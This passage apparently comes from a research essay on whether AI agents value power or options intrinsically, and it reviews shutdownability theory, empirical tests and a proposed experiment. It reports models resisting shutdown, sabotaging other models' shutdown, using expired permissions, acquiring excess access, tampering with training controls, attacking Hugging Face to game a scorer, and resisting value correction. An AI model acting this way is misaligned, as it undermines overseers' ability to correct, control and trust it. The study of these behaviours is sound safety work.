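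This lack of preference is different from valuing both runs equally. An agent that valued them equally would prefer the longer run if it contained one more paperclip, and might then resist shutdown. Thornley compares the POST agent to someone choosing an ice cream. She may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and still have none when chocolate chips are added to the mint, although she prefers mint with chips to plain mint. Some other change to the mint, such as adding raisins, would give her a preference, whereas no change to either run would give the POST agent one as long as the runs differ in length.

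People sometimes object that agents with incomplete preferences can end up paying for something they could have had for free. Thornley answers that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, as Gallow's resolute agents do.

He proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the chances of different trajectory lengths. It acts as if it were certain that it could not affect when it shuts down. Suppose it can pay 1 to make an early shutdown less likely:

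| | Utility of a short run | Utility of a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 30 | 50% | 20 |
| Pay to delay shutdown | 9 | 29 | 90% | 27 |

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser pays, because it expects 27 if it pays and 20 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each run length. Paying would leave it with 9 instead of 10 in a short run and 29 instead of 30 in a long one, so it does nothing.

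Designers can train such agents by reducing the reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length and preventing the agents from remembering which lengths they chose before. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports that this training roughly halved the probability that two small language models would give something up to influence when they shut down.

Thorstad objects that the method can make agents much less useful. In one test maze, an agent has two steps to collect coins, but it can press a button to get three more steps. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects both coins. An agent trained to be neutral presses it only about half the time, and would still do so if a longer run let it collect a thousand coins. The researchers' measure of usefulness does not capture this loss because it compares each run only with the best possible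 run of the same length. *Towards shutdownable agents* acknowledges that the number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but an agent could score well by that measure only by consistently choosing longer runs, which violates POST.

POST rules out some kinds of intrinsic option value but not others. An agent that valued having options at every moment, and added up that value over its life, would prefer longer lives. That preference violates POST, so training would have to remove it. But POST allows almost any preference between trajectories of the same length, including one for more options along the way. Suppose an agent that satisfies POST gains 2 units of value from having a spare server and gives up 1 to keep it. Keeping the server leaves the agent better off by 1 whether its trajectory is short or long, so it keeps the server.

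An agent that values options for their own sake might keep the ability to disable its off switch without using it. The engineer would still have reason to remove that ability, since the agent might use it if its preferences later changed. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) considers agents that could act to evade shutdown but do not.

Thornley's agents could also create other agents to work for them. According to a comment on *Towards shutdownable agents*, POST does not rule this out if creating them is worthwhile for every possible trajectory length, but people would probably notice, because the agents will not give up anything to avoid an earlier shutdown and so will not use resources to hide what they are doing for that reason. This is less reassuring for an agent that values what it holds. Such an agent would have a reason to hide a spare server if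 that could stop the engineer from taking it away, even if hiding it did not affect when the agent shuts down. If she found the server and the agent refused to return it, she could still switch the agent off, and the agent would not give up anything to stop her.

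## What tests of AI systems show so far

Researchers have tested whether language models resist shutdown, take more access than a job needs, or choose power when asked what they prefer. Each behavior has appeared in some models. But in nearly every case, keeping or gaining power could also have helped the model with something else, so the results don't show whether it valued the power for its own sake.

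### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known shutdown tests. As Thorstad describes them, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

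These models were trying to keep running, but they were also trying to do the maths the user had asked for. Shutdown would have interrupted that work, so resisting it had an obvious instrumental value. When the user told them to allow the shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above everything else. Grok 4 may have valued running for its own sake, or it may just have given a high priority to finishing the maths.

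Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The user asked it to keep requesting problems until there were none left and then submit all its answers. The third time it requested a problem, it learned that the next request would shut it down, so obeying meant never submitting anything. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model made the next request straight away. They ran each version 1,000 times:

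| What the user asked for | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allow a shutdown even if the problems remain unsolved | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its written reasoning was about finishing the task or saving its progress. The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in 500 runs each of o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

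The last row comes close to testing a model that has no further need to run, because staying on does nothing for the task once the model has submitted its answers. All three models shut down every time. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, so its true rate of resistance in this setting is probably below 0.3%. But a model that valued running would have produced the same result if it valued doing as people ask even more. To detect such a preference, researchers would have to leave out the request and make the model give something up to stay on. Google DeepMind's researchers also think there could be a mild preference for self-preservation that this experiment is too noisy to measure.

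A commenter on their post disagreed that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour. The commenter thought that the models do recognise that avoiding shutdown would help them, but not strongly enough to override an explicit order, and that developers can't write an order against every such behaviour. One of the researchers replied that the models were protecting a particular task, and that there was no need to add a general tendency to preserve themselves to the explanation. Both were describing a model that stays on in order to do something else, rather than for its own sake, but they disagreed about how far such reasoning will spread as models improve.

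Models may also protect each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports on experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash nearly always sabotaged the shutdown of another model it had got on well with. The prompts did not stress completing a task. In earlier research at Google DeepMind, models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves once the prompts left out such language. The new result is therefore harder to explain as a means of finishing a job. But Gemini was protecting another model's ability to run, not its own options. It could have been acting out of something like loyalty, or imitating stories in which characters rescue their friends.

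### Permission that has run out

An agent may also use access after its permission has ended because it doesn't know about the change. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested this by changing agents' permissions partway through a task. When a notice told them of the change, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models made at most one unauthorised completion, and the number for Google's Gemma fell from 34 to 10. In another version, the GPT model had a tool for checking its status. It used the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2.

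Most of these models stopped once they knew. In the remaining ten cases, Gemma could have misread the notice or prioritized the task over permission. The agents still had work to finish, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have kept the access with nothing left to do.

Outside experiments, often nobody asks agents to give access back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, warns that an agent can hold a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, usually without any mechanism detecting this. Only 72 of the 435 works in the survey deal with authority. A company that checked its systems might therefore find many agents with unused permissions, but this would show poor record-keeping rather than what the agents want.

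### Taking more than the job needs

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested mainly whether models would acquire power. They put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them ten ordinary maintenance jobs in a row. For each job, they defined the minimum access it required and looked for anything beyond that. For example, if a model's job was to stop the program using the most processing power, and it also installed a hidden program to record what administrators did, they counted that as power-seeking.

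Across 2,800 tasks, the estimated rate of power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5% across models, after a correction for errors by the AI judges. The judges caught every case in which researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, so they were at least not missing obvious examples. Other problems were more common, such as satisfying the letter of a task but not its purpose, and resisting changes to the model's goals.

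Azarm and colleagues chose jobs in which additional power would be useful but not necessary, so an agent that took more than the minimum might only have wanted insurance, as a careful human administrator might. They also tried to separate "intrinsic" tendencies from the effects of pressure, for instance by comparing runs with and without a threat to terminate the model. But by "intrinsic" they mean that a model seeks power without being pressured, and such a model could still be seeking power as a means to something else.

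*Instrumental Choices* covers both keeping power and taking more of it. Ten models worked on seven tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut. In one task, the shortcut was to move money from another team's budget without approval. In another, it was to tamper with the controls that were about to end a training run. The models took such a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases.

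One version of each task blocked the official route, so a model could succeed only by breaking the rule. Models broke the rule more often in this version than in the ordinary one, by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 more cases in 210 runs. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. They broke rules mostly when the task required it, which points to an instrumental motive.

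One comparison in the same benchmark comes closer to separating the motives. Two versions of each task permit the shortcut, but it is useful in only one. A model that took useless shortcuts as readily as useful ones would not be taking them because they help with the task. However, a model loses little by taking a permitted shortcut, so it might do so out of habit or curiosity.

Other benchmarks build the instrumental explanation into their scoring. *Instrumental Choices* says that tests such as InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark of instrumental goals in language models, often cover a single family of behaviours or put models under special kinds of pressure. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) studies versions of the OLMo-3 model saved during training and uses an AI judge to score each response from 0 to 1. The judge looks for unrequested goals, such as self-preservation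 or acquiring resources, that the model adopts "in service of achieving its assigned goal". If a model wanted resources for their own sake, the judge would leave the case out or count it as instrumental.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. This is the most dramatic example of AI agents acquiring access, though the evaluation was not a test of power-seeking. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were not cooperating on their tasks in the sense used here, since they were trying to cheat and recognised that the attack was out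 of scope.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make a cheat look legitimate to it.

They also mistakenly thought the scorer would read the records of their work to check how they had reached the answer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI did not use a scorer that did this. An observer who assumed the agents knew this might have concluded that they wanted access for its own sake, since they went to enormous trouble to get it and it was no use to them.

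Some of the agents' behaviour is evidence that they were not strongly attached to keeping their own options open. Several ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks, and some ended their own runs, so that the others could learn more about the scorer. However, the organisers of these experiments often recruited agents with little of their budget left, which weakens this evidence. One of the main organisers hoped that Hugging Face's systems would be connected to its own target, and seemed to lose interest in the attack when the others found no connection, as we would expect if it wanted access only as a means.

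Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and warn that these agents made errors. The incident also did not include a choice between keeping access known to be useless and getting something else, and that choice would settle the question.

### What models choose when asked

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, studied models' stated preferences rather than their behavior. The researchers gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They used the answers to estimate each model's utility for 500 outcomes. They then scored how much power each outcome would give an AI system and calculated how closely these power scores matched the utilities.

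The models' utilities were moderately correlated with non-coercive power, and this correlation did not change with the models' general ability. More capable models tended to be strongly averse to coercive power, with some exceptions. The correlation doesn't show that models value power as an end, because the right to own property, for example, would help an AI system with many other goals. The models also gave up nothing by choosing the outcome that gave them more power.

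To test whether models would accept correction, the researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had been reversed. Larger models were less inclined to accept the reversal of strong preferences. This result concerns models keeping their values rather than their options, and it too has an instrumental explanation. A model that currently prefers an outcome has reason to avoid changes that would make it work against that outcome. The researchers add that the result does not indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values.

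Mazeika and colleagues also tested directly whether models value some situations as means to an end. They wrote 20 short scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings. In one scenario, the first start had a 70% chance of leading to the good ending and the second a 20% chance. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, an agent that cares only about endings should value the starts at 7 and 2. Larger models' preferences fitted this pattern better, and the fit disappeared when the chances were unrealistic.

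Researchers could adapt this method to test whether a model values options for their own sake. They could describe two starting points that are certain to lead to the same ending, one of which gives the model more options along the way. If the model consistently preferred the one with more options, the ending could not explain its preference.

### Estimating how much an agent controls

Since empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect later events, it might seem a natural way to look for agents that hold on to power. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a way to estimate a version of it from the text of an agent's work. Their *effective empowerment* is the average information that the agent's action gives about a later state, once we know the present one:

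effective empowerment = E[log (P(later state | present state, action) / P(later state | present state))]

Klyubin and colleagues' original measure of empowerment is calculated using the most informative way the agent could choose its actions, while effective empowerment is calculated using the actions it actually takes. An agent with two buttons that reliably do different things has 1 bit of empowerment in the original sense, but if it always presses the left one, its effective empowerment is zero. Similarly, server access that an assistant keeps but never uses adds nothing to its effective empowerment, so the measure cannot detect an agent that merely keeps its options open.

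Empowerment is more useful for noticing when an agent gains control. Song and colleagues gave agents administrative tasks on a simulated shopping site that required finding a username and password and logging in first. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that could remember its previous step succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average effective empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. The true value cannot be negative, so the second figure reflects errors in the estimate.

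The agents had to log in to do their job, so they acquired access cooperatively and for a clear instrumental reason. Song and colleagues note that an agent with high empowerment does not necessarily seek power. In another test, the model Qwen strayed to outside websites in 40% of its runs on one set of tasks, which raised its estimated empowerment but did not help with the tasks.

### The missing experiment

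Two searches of preprints from 2025 onwards found no test in which a language model had to give something up to keep an option it had been credibly assured it would not need. The searches did not cover forums or company websites, where such a test might exist. Some of the methods needed for such a test are already available. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), for example, applies a method from economics to models' choices between hotel rooms, estimating how much they would pay for each feature.

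A suitable experiment could work as follows:

1. An agent does a series of ordinary jobs and has a limited number of steps in which to finish them.
2. Between jobs, it can keep or release a spare server. Keeping it uses up some steps, and the researchers vary how many.
3. The researchers tell it the chance that a later job will need the server, which would then save 40 steps. The chance is 20%, 5% or zero.
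4. In some of the runs with no chance of need, the agent has also seen that a free shared server does the same work just as well.
5. In separate runs, keeping the server is free, but the user plainly asks for it back.

The jobs should be the same in every version, so that researchers can check whether the agent does them equally well. The next table shows the most steps that agents with different motives would give up to keep the server. The hidden plan and the intrinsic value are each worth 3 steps. In the last column, the server also can't do anything except the assigned jobs.

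| Motive | 20% chance of need | 5% chance of need | No need, with a free substitute | Same, and no other possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance only | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insurance and a hidden plan to misuse the server | 11 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Insurance and the server's intrinsic value | 11 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The request in the final step tests how the agent weighs its motive against what people want. If it paid to keep a useless server but returned it when asked, it would be like the yielder. If it paid and refused the request, it would be like the keeper. If it never paid but still refused, it might not have understood the request or might have ignored it out of habit.

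Researchers could test acquisition by starting some agents without the server and letting them spend extra steps to get it. Like the players in the door game, an agent might give something up to keep what it has but not to get more. Doing nothing should keep the server in half the runs and release it in the other half, so that researchers don't mistake a tendency to leave things as they are for a preference. They would also need to check that the agent saves steps elsewhere, because if it doesn't care how many steps it uses, spending them on the server isn't evidence that it values the server.

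*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested had a measurable default attitude to risk, but that their preferences changed with how the options were presented. An unusual attitude to risk could affect what an agent pays for the server when it has a 5% or 20% chance of needing it, but not when it has no chance of needing it. To account for the effects of presentation, researchers would have to vary the wording and order of the choices. They should also test beforehand whether the agent understands the price and the stated chance, because an agent that misread "no chance" as "a small chance" would seem to value the server for its own sake.

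Imitation is a harder problem, because models learn from text in which people hoard things and fictional machines refuse to be switched off. If a model consistently gives up steps for a useless server, it has a preference in the sense used here, even if it learned that preference by imitating people. But if the model is playing a character suggested by the prompt, the behavior should stop when the setting changes. Researchers could test this by replacing the servers and off switches with dull, unfamiliar resources.

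A model that suspects a test may return the server because it thinks the researchers want it to, or keep it because it expects a trick. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, Gemini questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the non-compliant runs. It did so in 89% of the non-compliant runs that included an advance warning, though there were fewer of these. Placing the choice within long periods of realistic work might make a model less suspicious, and the free substitute would give it less reason to keep the server in case of a trick. Neither would rule out suspicions that the model did not state.

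Some agents will pay for a useless server by mistake. The researchers could estimate how often this happens by offering agents something that gives them no options, such as a copy of an expired licence. If agents paid for the licence 2% of the time and the server 5% of the time, the experiment would need about 590 runs with each item to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.
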